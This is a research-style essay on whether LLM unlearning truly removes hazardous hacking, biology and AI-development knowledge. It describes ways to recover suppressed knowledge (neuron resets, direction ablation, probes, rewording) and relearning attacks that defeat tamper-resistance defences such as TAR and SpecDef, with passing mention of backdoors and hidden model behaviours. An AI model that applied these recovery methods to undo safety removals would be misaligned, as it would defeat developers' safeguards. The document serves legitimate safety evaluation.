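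If a model ranks the right answer first much more often than chance, it must still hold some information that separates right answers from wrong ones. That information may not be knowledge of the subject, since right answers sometimes differ in style. A tester can check by scoring the options without the question, or by giving the test to a model that never learned the subject. A poor ranking is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because anything that garbles the model's predictions will spoil the ranking even if the model still holds the fact.

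In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for remaining hacking knowledge in publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned using WMDP's hacking material. They conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they tested 23 models on all 1,987 hacking questions. On the standard test, accuracy had fallen towards chance while general performance held up. But when they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

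"Most" is a fairly demanding standard here. Before unlearning, Zephyr answered 44% of the hacking questions correctly. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 25% of the answers and got another 19% right by luck. On the questions it got right, a model that kept all its knowledge but guessed afresh on the rest would score about 68%, while a model that had lost everything would score 25%. A score above 50% is therefore closer to the first figure than to the second. Real guesses are less random than this, though. If both models favour options that sound right, both figures rise, and only a comparison model that never learned hacking could show by how much.

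### How a few dozen neurons can hide an answer

Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly it fires. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons have confused researchers because researchers looked mainly at what makes neurons fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

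This makes it possible to compare individual neurons before and after unlearning, and to restore some of them to their earlier state. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several of the models, restoring a few dozen neurons made some of the lost answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, according to Infobae.

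The restored neurons came from the original model, but the companion piece makes it unlikely that they brought the facts with them. Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and 新智元 reports that for 15 of them, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose a single fact. By that measure, a few dozen neurons are too few to store many facts, so most of what came back must have been in neurons that unlearning had left working. This argument gets stronger as a reset restores more answers.

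The methods that scored best on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input triggers. In these models, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on hacking text than they did before unlearning, but still fire weakly on other text. Infobae describes their output as noise that ruins the calculation of the answer without removing the knowledge. This closely resembles the earlier explanation of RMU, in which a few layers detect the subject and flood the later ones with an irrelevant signal.

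A calculation with made-up numbers shows how so few neurons could do this. Suppose the residual stream carries the answer as a signal of length 10, and one neuron normally adds 0.5 in an unrelated direction. At 50 times its usual strength, it adds 25. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length, so the signal's effect depends on its share of the total. That share falls from almost 100% to 10/√(10² + 25²), or 37%. Thirty such neurons, each adding 25 in a direction unrelated to the others, would reduce it to about 7%. Returning those thirty to their usual strength would restore the signal, because nothing else had changed.

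With gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and Tamper Attack Resistance, the model instead seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it just before the output. The neurons that suppress it were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made them fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, according to 新智元, and up to several hundred times with Tamper Attack Resistance. Because these neurons are active so broadly, the damage spreads to text unrelated to hacking. This fits Che and colleagues' finding that a model unlearned with Tamper Attack Resistance could barely hold a conversation.

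### Why a good score may require hiding

Shone and Dunlap also argue that a method that really erased dangerous information might do badly on current tests. Developers train the model to forget a particular collection of text, then test it on questions about the whole subject, and many of the answers may not appear in that collection. A method that deleted only the facts in the collection should not affect unrelated facts outside it. If a method lowers accuracy on those unrelated facts, it has probably taught the model to react to the subject as a whole.

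This would also explain why independent facts came back in Deeb and Roger's held-out fact test. If unlearning had taught the model a single reaction to the subject, training on any part of the subject could turn that reaction off everywhere. Restoring one fact would not bring back the rest if unlearning had deleted them one at a time.

This suggests that developers face a choice between making a model fail across the whole subject of AI development and deleting specific facts about it. No forget set could list every fact and technique a model has learned about training neural networks, so a developer who wants the model to fail across the subject will tend to get a model that reacts to the subject as a whole, which hides the knowledge without removing it. A laboratory that wants to remove a few hundred internal results can list them all, so a method that deletes only listed facts would be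 enough, although it would appear to fail on a benchmark modelled on WMDP.

Even when the facts to delete are listed, deleting them can affect others. The neuron that promotes "John" is used for facts about both a hacking tool and the New Testament, and a neuron that promotes "Adam" might be used for both an optimiser and the book of Genesis. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues more generally that models aren't organised in a way that lends itself to surgical removal. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that a model used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. So a model that has really lost a fact about optimisers may give a plausible wrong answer, and a tester shouldn't take fluent mistakes as a sign of hidden knowledge.

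Inc. Russia points out that the study doesn't prove complete removal impossible, since its results concern particular models and methods. The models were also small, with about 460,000 neurons each. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, raises a broader doubt in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Commenting on similar work by another researcher, he warns that people may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure they have the complete picture. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that a model contains no residue. It matters less for the resets, because a lost answer that returns when someone restores a neuron is evidence of residue even if nobody knows exactly what the neuron does.

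### What a probe can read

Li and colleagues tried a simple kind of classifier, called a probe, on RMU. To build one, the tester runs the model on many true and false statements and records the activations h at one layer. The probe then learns weights w and a number b so that w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The language model doesn't change.

A probe combines many activations because single neurons often mean little on their own. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A probe for "cat" could use the weights +1, +1 and −1, which give a total of 2 for "cat" and 0 for the other two, even though no neuron fires only for "cat".

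The danger is that the probe learns the answers itself. A layer of a small language model might have 4,096 activations, which gives the probe 4,097 numbers to adjust. That is enough to fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 statements, even one chosen by coin toss. If a tester trains a probe on 1,000 statements about optimisers, a perfect score on those same statements is therefore no evidence of what the model knows.

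The tester therefore has to use facts that the probe wasn't trained on and that are independent of the training facts, as in the held-out fact test. Even then, the probe might be detecting a difference in style between true and false statements. Running the same procedure on a model that never learned the subject would show how well a probe can do without the knowledge. If the probe does much better on the unlearned model, that is good evidence of residue. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to answer questions, because a probe detects a correlation, and the information may have no effect on the model's later layers.

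A probe that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues' probes found almost nothing in a model unlearned with RMU, yet Łucki and colleagues later recovered RMU's full biology score without any training. These results are compatible if a model retrieves facts as it processes a question. Noise in an early layer could then prevent the retrieval and keep the fact out of the activations, where the probe looks, even though the weights still store it.

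If a model suppresses its answers near the output, a probe on the middle layers should still recover them, but one on the last layers might fail. Testers should therefore probe every layer and try to switch off any disruption before concluding that the model has lost a fact.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

To find out how to switch off the disruption, researchers can compare activations before and after unlearning. They run both models on the same forget-set text, subtract the original's average activations at a layer from the unlearned model's, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction d along which unlearning has shifted the model. While the unlearned model runs, they replace its activations h with

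h′ = h − (h·d)d,

which removes everything that lies along d and leaves the rest.

Because this method treats every question the same way, it can hardly give the model the answers to individual questions, such as B for one and C for the next. If many right answers return, they almost certainly come from the model. Failure to recover them is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the unlearning may have changed the model in several directions, or by a different amount for each question.

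Shone and Dunlap removed one direction of this kind from models unlearned with the K-FADE and CUT methods. 新智元 reports that the share of right answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. If that share refers to the same questions as the main test, these models scored below half before the removal and were not among the 14. They still had most of their hacking knowledge, so 14 is probably an undercount of the models with substantial residue.

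In 2026 another researcher tried something similar on biology, as a short AI safety training project. It covered six unlearned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. Two of the six versions used ILU, an add-on meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and one used IDK-AP, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know. The table shows the best result of removing a direction for the four models that recovered.

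| Method | Share of the loss recovered | After unlearning | With the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| RMU with ILU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

Removing random directions had no significant effect. Gradient difference and NPO with ILU showed no confirmed recovery, but both made the model's text so poor that the lack of recovery is not evidence of clean removal.

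The same project tested whether the models were refusing to answer. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in chat models. Only the model unlearned using RMU with ILU allowed a clean test. Removing the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not improve its biology accuracy, and the result ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. This model therefore did not hide its knowledge by refusing, though Roger's comparison of unlearning with refusal training still seems right about how easily people can reverse them. Training the RMU model on school mathematics problems raised its biology score to 69.5%, a further hint that the knowledge was intact.

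The researcher also read the models' written reasoning, which makes the recovery look less complete. Among the answers that became correct after the direction was removed, the reasoning supported the right answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In the rest, the model chose the right option but gave an explanation that contradicted it or made no sense. Answers that had been right all along had sound reasoning only 63% and 60% of the time, so much of the confusion came from the damage that unlearning had done, not from false recovery. The samples were small. The NPO model wrote incoherent text for every question, so its 64% probably overstates how much usable knowledge returned.

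Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, ran into the same problem with backdoors. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the activations in chosen directions, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this does to written answers. A direction based on the backdoor's trigger worked better, but they noted that a user normally wouldn't know the trigger. In unlearning, the forgotten subject plays the role of the trigger, and anyone who wants the knowledge back already knows what that subject is.

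Comparing a model's activations before and after unlearning can reveal which subject a developer tried to remove. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations that researchers can use to identify the subject (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Most unlearning is also fine-tuning on a narrow subject, so it should leave similar traces whether or not the knowledge survives. The size of the difference doesn't show whether the removal worked, because noise can change a model greatly without erasing any facts, and removing one fact may change only a few dozen neurons.

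Shone and Dunlap showed how useful the comparison can be in a blind test on 58 models with hidden behaviours, such as giving hints about a secret word but never saying it. 新智元 reports that an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the behaviour 40% of the time when it could see only a model's outputs. Its success rate rose to 61% when it could also push the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when it had neuron readings as well. The test did not involve unlearning, and the researchers knew each model's hidden behaviour. But a similar auditor might help a developer who suspects that an unlearned model has kept more knowledge than its test scores suggest.

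Knowledge may also remain in parts of the model that unlearning methods tend to ignore. Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which already carries some of the token's meaning. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that knowledge returns after unlearning partly because existing methods overlook the embeddings, and they propose a tool that removes features of the target concept from them. RMU, as Li and colleagues used it, changed only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr, so it would have left the embedding of a word like "backpropagation" unchanged. Removing AI-development knowledge from embeddings is difficult because words like "gradient", "layer" and "loss" also have ordinary uses.

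### Asking the question differently

All these measurements except answer probabilities require access to the model's activations, and some also require the original model. A user with chat access can only change the prompt. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

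Unlearning may only teach a model to react to a familiar kind of question, in which case rewording the question can bring the answer back. If a reworded question produces a specific fact that isn't in the prompt and couldn't be guessed, the fact must still be in the model. Failed rewordings don't show that the fact is gone, because another might succeed even after a hundred have failed. A test of AI-development knowledge should at least describe the same fault in academic language, as a customer's complaint, and as a raw log.

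### From remembered facts to research skills

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which detect facts better than skills. A model that ranks 1948 above three other dates for the founding of the World Health Organization, and does equally well on hundreds of similar questions, has kept much of the relevant knowledge. Those results are weaker evidence that it can still do research, which requires more than picking an answer from a short list.

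Suppose a training run has failed, and only one of 1,000 possible combinations of settings would fix it. An unlearned model ranks that combination 40th, above 960 of the 999 wrong ones. In a multiple-choice test with three wrong combinations chosen at random, the right one would therefore come first about 89% of the time, and the tester would find strong signs of remaining knowledge. But an engineer following the model's ranking would have to try 39 wrong combinations first. Careful test writers lower the 89% by choosing more plausible wrong answers, but the model still gets a short list that a researcher wouldn't have.

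How useful the knowledge that remains after unlearning is depends on how much time and computing power each attempt takes. It is almost as useful as the original skill if an attempt takes a minute on a tiny model, but nearly worthless if an attempt takes three weeks on thousands of processors.

Shone and Dunlap's result has the same limitation, since the study didn't assess whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, as Infobae notes. A model might recognise the right facts and still be unable to write a working program, because noise that only slightly changes how it ranks four multiple-choice answers can ruin a program of several hundred lines. In long tasks, small errors can also accumulate as the model builds on its own mistakes.

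Multiple-choice tests can also miss skills that survive unlearning, so finding no trace of the removed facts is only weak evidence that a model can no longer debug a training run.

Researchers could test skills more directly by combining these methods with real tasks. They would give the same set of broken training runs to three models to repair: the original model, the unlearned model, and the unlearned model with the shift in its activations removed. If removing the shift restored the ability to repair the runs without further training, the skill must have remained in the weights. The original model should also do the tasks with the same direction removed, to show how much harm the intervention itself does. If the ability did not return, the result would be harder to interpret, since the unlearning might have deleted the skill or damaged the model's ability to do any long task. Testing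 the models on repairing broken weather simulations, which requires many of the same programming skills, would help distinguish these two explanations.

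## Attempts to make unlearning resist retraining

Researchers have responded to relearning attacks in two ways. Some try to make the unlearned model slow to learn from further training. Others try to remove more of the knowledge, so that further training has less to uncover. A defence that only delays an attacker has to delay them for a long time, because text on machine learning is free and plentiful.

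### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) was the only one of the eight methods in Che and colleagues' comparison that held up fairly well under fine-tuning. It includes the attack in the unlearning process. In each round the developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for some number of steps, as an attacker would. The developer then measures how much the copy knows and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less next time. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that make

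R(θ) + λ × average over simulated attacks of K(A(θ))

as small as possible. Here R is the prediction error on the retain set, A(θ) is the model after an attack, and K is the hazardous knowledge it then shows. Working out exactly how a change in θ would carry through dozens of attack steps is very expensive, so a common shortcut is to calculate the correction on the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

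Developers train the model only against the attacks they thought to simulate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took a published TAR model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and retrained it on biology questions from WMDP. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the model appeared tamper-resistant, as 510 steps raised its accuracy on other WMDP questions only from 29.0% to 30.7%. With a learning rate five times as high, about 126 steps raised it to 60.9%.

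The defence also left Che and colleagues' TAR model barely able to hold a conversation. For AI development, the simulated attacks would have to cover papers, code and training logs, and the retain term would have to preserve the model's ability to be fine-tuned on ordinary statistics.

### Making the surroundings flat

Sharpness-aware methods start from the idea that unlearning is fragile if a tiny change to the weights can reverse it. At each step they find the small change δ that would most restore the forgotten material, and then train the model to stay ignorant even with that change in place:

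minimise over θ the maximum, over all δ no longer than ρ, of L_forget(θ + δ).

The length ρ sets how far around the model this protection should reach. Finding δ takes an extra gradient calculation, which roughly doubles the computation per step. NPO-SAM applies this method to negative preference optimisation (NPO). The gain was small in Rosati and colleagues' tests. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the NPO-SAM model scored above 60% on the biology questions after 43 steps of retraining, compared with 40 for the plain NPO model.

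Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that flatness needs a partner. Suppose a model has just two weights. The first, u, has to move from 0 to 1 for the model to regain a fact, and the second, v, affects everything else and should stay near 0. The attacker's loss is

L = ½m(u − 1)² + ½s·v²,

where m and s are the curvatures in the two directions. If m is tiny, the ground between the model and the fact is almost flat and each training step covers little distance. The attacker can compensate with a higher learning rate, but above 2/s each step overshoots in v by more than the last, and training blows up. Just below that limit, closing half of the remaining gap in u takes about 0.35 × s/m steps when s is much larger than m. With m = 0.01 and s = 1 that is about 35 steps, and with s = 100 it is about 3,500.

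The ratio s/m is the condition number, and earlier work tried to slow attackers by making it large. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this isn't enough by itself. The usual argument gives only an upper limit on the error that remains after a number of steps, and the error can fall quickly even when that limit falls slowly. In the example, if the fact lay along v instead of u, the attacker would recover it almost at once however large the ratio was. Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the remaining error, which shows that the defender also needs the attacker's loss to slope gently near the released weights.

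Their method, BECON, therefore adds two kinds of term to the training loss. One takes a small step in the direction an attacker would retrain the model and penalises the model if this step helps the attacker. The other increases the condition number. Nobody can compute the true curvatures of a model with billions of weights, so BECON divides each batch of hazardous text into small groups and uses the size of each group's gradient as a rough substitute. It increases the largest of these sizes and decreases the smallest.

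In tests with Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, relearning on 60 samples from the forget set brought accuracy to 63% after unlearning with NPO alone. After NPO with BECON, accuracy rose from about 26% to only 36%. In another test, three passes over relearning text raised accuracy to 51% with NPO alone and left the BECON model's accuracy unchanged.

These experiments all used one learning rate, 10⁻⁵, and the paper's other experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. In those, the researchers immunised Llama 2 against fine-tuning that teaches it to comply with harmful requests, then varied the learning rate and length of that fine-tuning. The model gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 34% at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and 55% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. Longer training also raised the rate, from 1% after five passes to 52.5% after a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON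 slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. The task and the kind of fine-tuning were different, so these figures don't carry over directly, but the unlearning result was obtained at the learning rate where BECON worked best in the other experiments.

Immunising Llama 2 took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as TAR, but used less memory. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, but its accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%.

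### Changing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that ordinary unlearning is fragile because it breaks general ideas that harmful and harmless facts share. Retraining on almost any related text, they say, repairs those ideas, and the model can then use the unlearned facts again.

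A weight update meant to remove one text can also damage the model's performance on others. Let a be the activations entering a layer on a forget-set text, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The update to the layer's weights is −η·g·aᵀ, where η is the learning rate. On another text with activations b, this changes the layer's output by −η·g·(a·b), so the harm to that text depends on how much a and b overlap.

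Suppose the first entry of a stands for "adjusting numbers to reduce an error" and the second for "the Adam optimiser". A sentence about Adam might have activations (3, 1) and a sentence about fitting a regression (3, 0). The Adam sentence has an overlap of 10 with itself and 9 with the regression sentence, so unlearning it disturbs the regression sentence 90% as strongly as the Adam sentence itself. If the developer removes the shared entry from a before calculating the update, the Adam sentence is left with (0, 1). The overlaps become 1 and 0, so the update no longer disturbs the regression sentence. In a small Llama model, Sondej and Yang found that unlearning the capital of France disturbed the model's knowledge of the capital of Spain 84% as strongly.

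CIR finds the shared parts automatically. It records activations and gradients over the whole forget set, computes their average and the directions in which they vary most (24 for activations, 36 for gradients), and subtracts these before each update. What remains should be specific to the text being processed.

CIR also uses a different training objective. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text no longer point in their original direction. The model can achieve this by adding a large random signal to them, which is close to how RMU hides knowledge. CIR instead shrinks the component that lies along the original output, so adding noise doesn't help meet the objective.

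They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B, using 112 biology facts and 165 hacking facts from WMDP, with three short sentences about each. They stopped CIR once the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the competing methods a rise of up to 3%. The attack was a form of the held-out fact test that retrained the model for 100 passes over four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers did on biology and 30 times as much on hacking.

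Such ratios are hard to interpret because Circuit Breakers had almost no effect, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio. The absolute figures are more modest. In one comparison on hacking, without any retain-set training, accuracy after the attack was 57.2% with Circuit Breakers and 37.4% with CIR. CIR's result is a real improvement but still above chance. A fifth of the facts is also only about 22 questions for biology and 33 for hacking, so a single question changes the result by several points.

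In 50 of their unlearning runs, accuracy that a model lost before its retain-set error had risen by 0.1% mostly stayed lost after the attack, while accuracy lost later could come back. This finding may prove more useful than the method. If it holds for other models, developers could spot fragile unlearning before running any attack. It would also help explain why Deeb and Roger, who tolerated much more damage, recovered nearly everything.

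CIR took about 2.2 seconds per biology fact on one graphics processor, so a million facts would take about 26 days. Sondej and Yang expect the bottleneck to be writing the facts down, not computing time. CIR looks like the most suitable of the methods here for a laboratory that wants to remove a list of internal results. It is much less suitable for removing research skill, because it treats whatever the examples in the forget set have in common as irrelevant, and examples of debugging training runs have the skill itself in common.

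Selective removal in one language can also fail to carry over fully to others. In the same small Llama, unlearning France's capital in English had about half the effect in German and almost none in Portuguese (4%). A model trained to unlearn an optimiser's settings in English prose might therefore still fill them in correctly when it writes code.

### Unlearning in stages

Layered unlearning divides the forget set into parts, such as A, B and C. The developer first removes A while training the model to keep B and C, then removes A and B while keeping C, and finally removes all three. If an attacker later retrains the model on C, it should return to something like its state after the second stage, when it retained C but not A or B. The method shouldn't protect C in the same way against retraining on A, because the model never went through a stage in which it retained A but not C.

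This makes the method hard to evaluate. Deeb and Roger expected their test to fail on a model that hides each fact in a different place, and layered unlearning deliberately produces something closer to such a model. A low score after retraining on C could mean that the model has lost A or that a separate mechanism is hiding it. A tester would have to retrain on each part in turn and also check for remaining knowledge with methods that don't involve training. Layered unlearning also takes more compute as the number of parts grows, because each stage is another unlearning run.

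The defence seems weak for AI development in any case. It helps when the attacker has text on only some of the forgotten material, but an ordinary machine-learning textbook would cover optimisers, architectures and debugging.

### Starting again with new weights

All these methods keep the old weights, so they have to deal with any knowledge left in them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead uses distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. The developer first applies any ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, even a shallow one. The developer then trains a student with random starting weights on the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the teacher but does not appear in those outputs cannot reach the student.

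A cheaper version starts from a partly randomised copy of the teacher. If w is one of the teacher's weights and n a random number, the student's starting weight is

w′ = (1 − a)·w + a·n.

When a = 0, the student is identical to the teacher, including the knowledge that unlearning left behind, and when a = 1, it is a new model. Values in between keep some of the expensive training and some of the risk that retraining will bring the knowledge back.

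Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation. By a standard estimate, training a model with N weights takes about 6N calculations per token, and running a teacher of the same size on that token takes another 2N. Distillation therefore takes a third more computation per token than ordinary training, and takes less in total only if the student needs much less text than the teacher did. Developers who already distil large models into small ones for sale would need little extra computation, since they would only have to apply unlearning to the large model first.

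A student model can still learn the unwanted knowledge if the teacher's outputs reveal it, and they may. Many of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined still gave right answers the highest probability. A student trained to copy such probabilities on text about machine learning would learn some of what the developer wanted to remove. Keeping machine-learning text out of the distillation set should reduce this, but the developer would again have to decide what counts as machine learning.

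For a procedural skill like rescuing a training run, though, starting over with a new student model has an advantage over all the other methods, because nobody has to list the skill's components. This works as long as the teacher reliably fails to demonstrate the skill and the student never learns it from another source. The student would still learn programming and statistics from the teacher.

### How much retraining the claims allow for

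The table shows the retraining used for the main results. The TAR and NPO-SAM runs stopped soon after accuracy passed 60%, so an attacker could reach higher accuracy than those figures show.

| Defence | Model and subject | Retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Llama 8B, biology | Up to 510 steps on 1,020 WMDP questions, five learning rates | 61–64%; 31% at the lowest rate | Very poor conversation |
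| NPO-SAM | Llama 8B, biology | The same | 60–65%; 46% at the lowest rate | About twice the computing per step |
| NPO with BECON | Zephyr-7B, biology | 60 forget-set samples, one learning rate | 36% | Slow training; some benchmark losses on Llama 2 |
| CIR | Llama 3.1 8B, hacking | 100 passes over other facts, one attack | 37% | About five minutes on one processor |

CIR's attacker trained for a hundred passes but never saw text about the facts in question, while TAR's attacker trained for 510 steps on questions from the same exam, so CIR's test was not necessarily the tougher one. Neither BECON nor CIR has been tested against the attack that defeated TAR. Rosati and colleagues left CIR out because no public model was available to test.

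They tested ten earlier defences, and all of them failed once the learning rate was varied. The next table shows the average number of steps a model took to pass 60% accuracy, or its final accuracy if it didn't do so within 510 steps.

| Model | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 55.8% | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 50.6% | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 45.6% | 43 | 63 |
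| Gradient difference | 44.4% | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 30.7% | 66 | 66 |
| Model pretrained on filtered data | – | 47.6% | 126 |

The original Llama, in the first row, scored only about 50% before any retraining, which is below the target, yet it reached the target in as few as ten steps. At six questions per step, that is 60 questions, too few to teach it much biology, so most of the gain probably came from learning how the exam works. The table therefore doesn't show that the old knowledge came back, but it does show how much extra retraining the defences require of an attacker. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the model defended with TAR needed 46 more steps than a model with no defence, which is fewer than 300 extra questions.

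The filtered model resisted retraining longest, although it comes from a different family and its developers never trained it on the hazardous material. Its result is a rough upper limit on how well distillation into a new student could resist this attack.

### Why slowing the attacker has a limit

Rosati and colleagues also built the purest version of a defence that works by slowing training. Their method, SpecDef, picks a few layers, multiplies the strongest components of each layer's weights by a large number α, and inserts an extra layer that divides by the same number. The two changes cancel, so the model's answers stay the same, and its MMLU score moved by less than a point. But the loss becomes extremely steep, which in the two-weight example means a very large s. If s/m were a million, closing half the gap would take about 350,000 steps, and raising the learning rate only ruins the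 model. With α at 10,000, every attempt to retrain an unlearned Llama on the biology questions ruined it within about 20 steps.

The same steepness also hinders any other training. A bank that fine-tuned the model on its own documents would ruin it too. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions could target particular kinds of text.

They then prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Under fairly mild assumptions about the rest of the network, only the weight matrices can make the loss arbitrarily steep. The attacker can replace one layer that multiplies by a million with three consecutive layers that each multiply by 100, which gives the same output and which training can cope with. In general, spreading a factor of M over k layers reduces the factor in each layer to the kth root of M, while the model grows only in proportion to k. The defender can keep raising M with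 no extra computation, but the number of layers the attacker needs grows with the logarithm of M.

In the experiment with a factor of a million on one layer, adding two layers let the model pass 60% in 100 steps. Undoing the defence on every layer of a small 360-million-parameter model took four to ten times as many parameters, depending on α. An increase of that size is a nuisance for a hobbyist with a large model, but only a minor expense for a company or a government.

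The proof covers defences that slow training by making the loss steep. TAR, RMU and the other older methods don't do this. The researchers found that the weight matrices in those models had about the same strength as the original's, so the theorem doesn't rule the methods out as a class. They seem to rely on flatness instead, which proved easier to remove. After 20 layers were mildly steepened, the RMU model passed 60% after 23 steps, at a setting where it had previously stayed below 60% for all 510. TAR was a partial exception. It averaged 51%, and some runs broke the model.

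CIR and distillation fall outside the argument for a better reason, which is that they aim to leave less knowledge in the weights. No rearrangement of layers can restore a fact that isn't there, so the attacker has to supply the missing text and train the model on it, however fast each step is. The theorem doesn't cover whether either method actually removes knowledge at scale, which has to be tested by experiment. The analysis also excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, and no defence built into one model's weights could stop them.

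### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Unlearning can remove only what a model has already learned. AI development changes quickly, and a model downloaded today could learn about a new optimiser from papers published next year. Gradient sealing, proposed in September 2026, is meant to stop a model from acquiring a capability it does not yet have.

That seems to suit AI development better than virology, where much of the dangerous material is already in print. But a developer needs some way to recognise the kind of learning it wants to block, and there are no examples of techniques that nobody has invented. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their own protection may weaken when the attacker's data differ substantially from the data used to build it. The protection still worked in a test with a different collection of harmful requests, where about 3% of answers were harmful, compared with 11–16% for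 an undefended model. However, only a tenth of the training data in that test was harmful, and two collections of harmful requests are far more alike than today's optimisers and whatever replaces them.

Because a new training technique is usually published as some algebra and a page of Python, a defense broad enough to stop a model from learning it would probably also stop the model from learning a new statistical method or software library. SpecDef illustrates the extreme case, in which nobody can fine-tune the model for anything. Some developers might accept that for a model they never meant customers to adapt. To the extent that a defense works by making the loss surface steep and training slow, the attack on SpecDef should work against it too.

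Unlearning that resists retraining could still be worth having for a narrower target, such as a laboratory's unpublished methods, because the laboratory has examples of them and can describe what it wants to block. It would have to update the unlearning as its methods changed, which it can do for a model on its own servers but not for one that people have already downloaded.

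## Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. With pretraining data filtering, a developer instead removes text on a subject before training, so the model never learns it. The 2023 proposal to leave out machine-learning papers did not include an experiment. Since 2025, researchers have trained filtered models from scratch and measured how hard it is to teach them the missing subject, but they filtered out biology and medicine, not machine learning.

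A filtered model should be harder to restore than an edited one. RMU and similar methods seem to leave most facts in the weights and disrupt their use, so an attacker only has to undo the disruption. A filtered model never learned the facts, so the attacker has to supply each one. Suppose a subject has 1,000 independent facts and the attacker has text about 100 of them. Training on that text may bring back most of the 1,000 in an edited model, as Deeb and Roger found with their dates, but a filtered model can learn only the 100.

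Real facts are related to each other, so a model that understands statistics can guess some of what it would have read about optimisers. An attacker with a complete textbook can also teach the model the whole subject. At best, filtering makes restoring the knowledge as hard as teaching it for the first time.

### A keyword search and a classifier

EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open models, and the UK AI Security Institute ran the most thorough test. *Deep Ignorance* used two filters in sequence on its training data to try to keep a model from learning the biology that WMDP tests.

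The first filter is a keyword search. The researchers had a Llama model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set and kept 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to those papers. Any document with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data. On a labelled test set, the search found 98% of the hazardous documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless.

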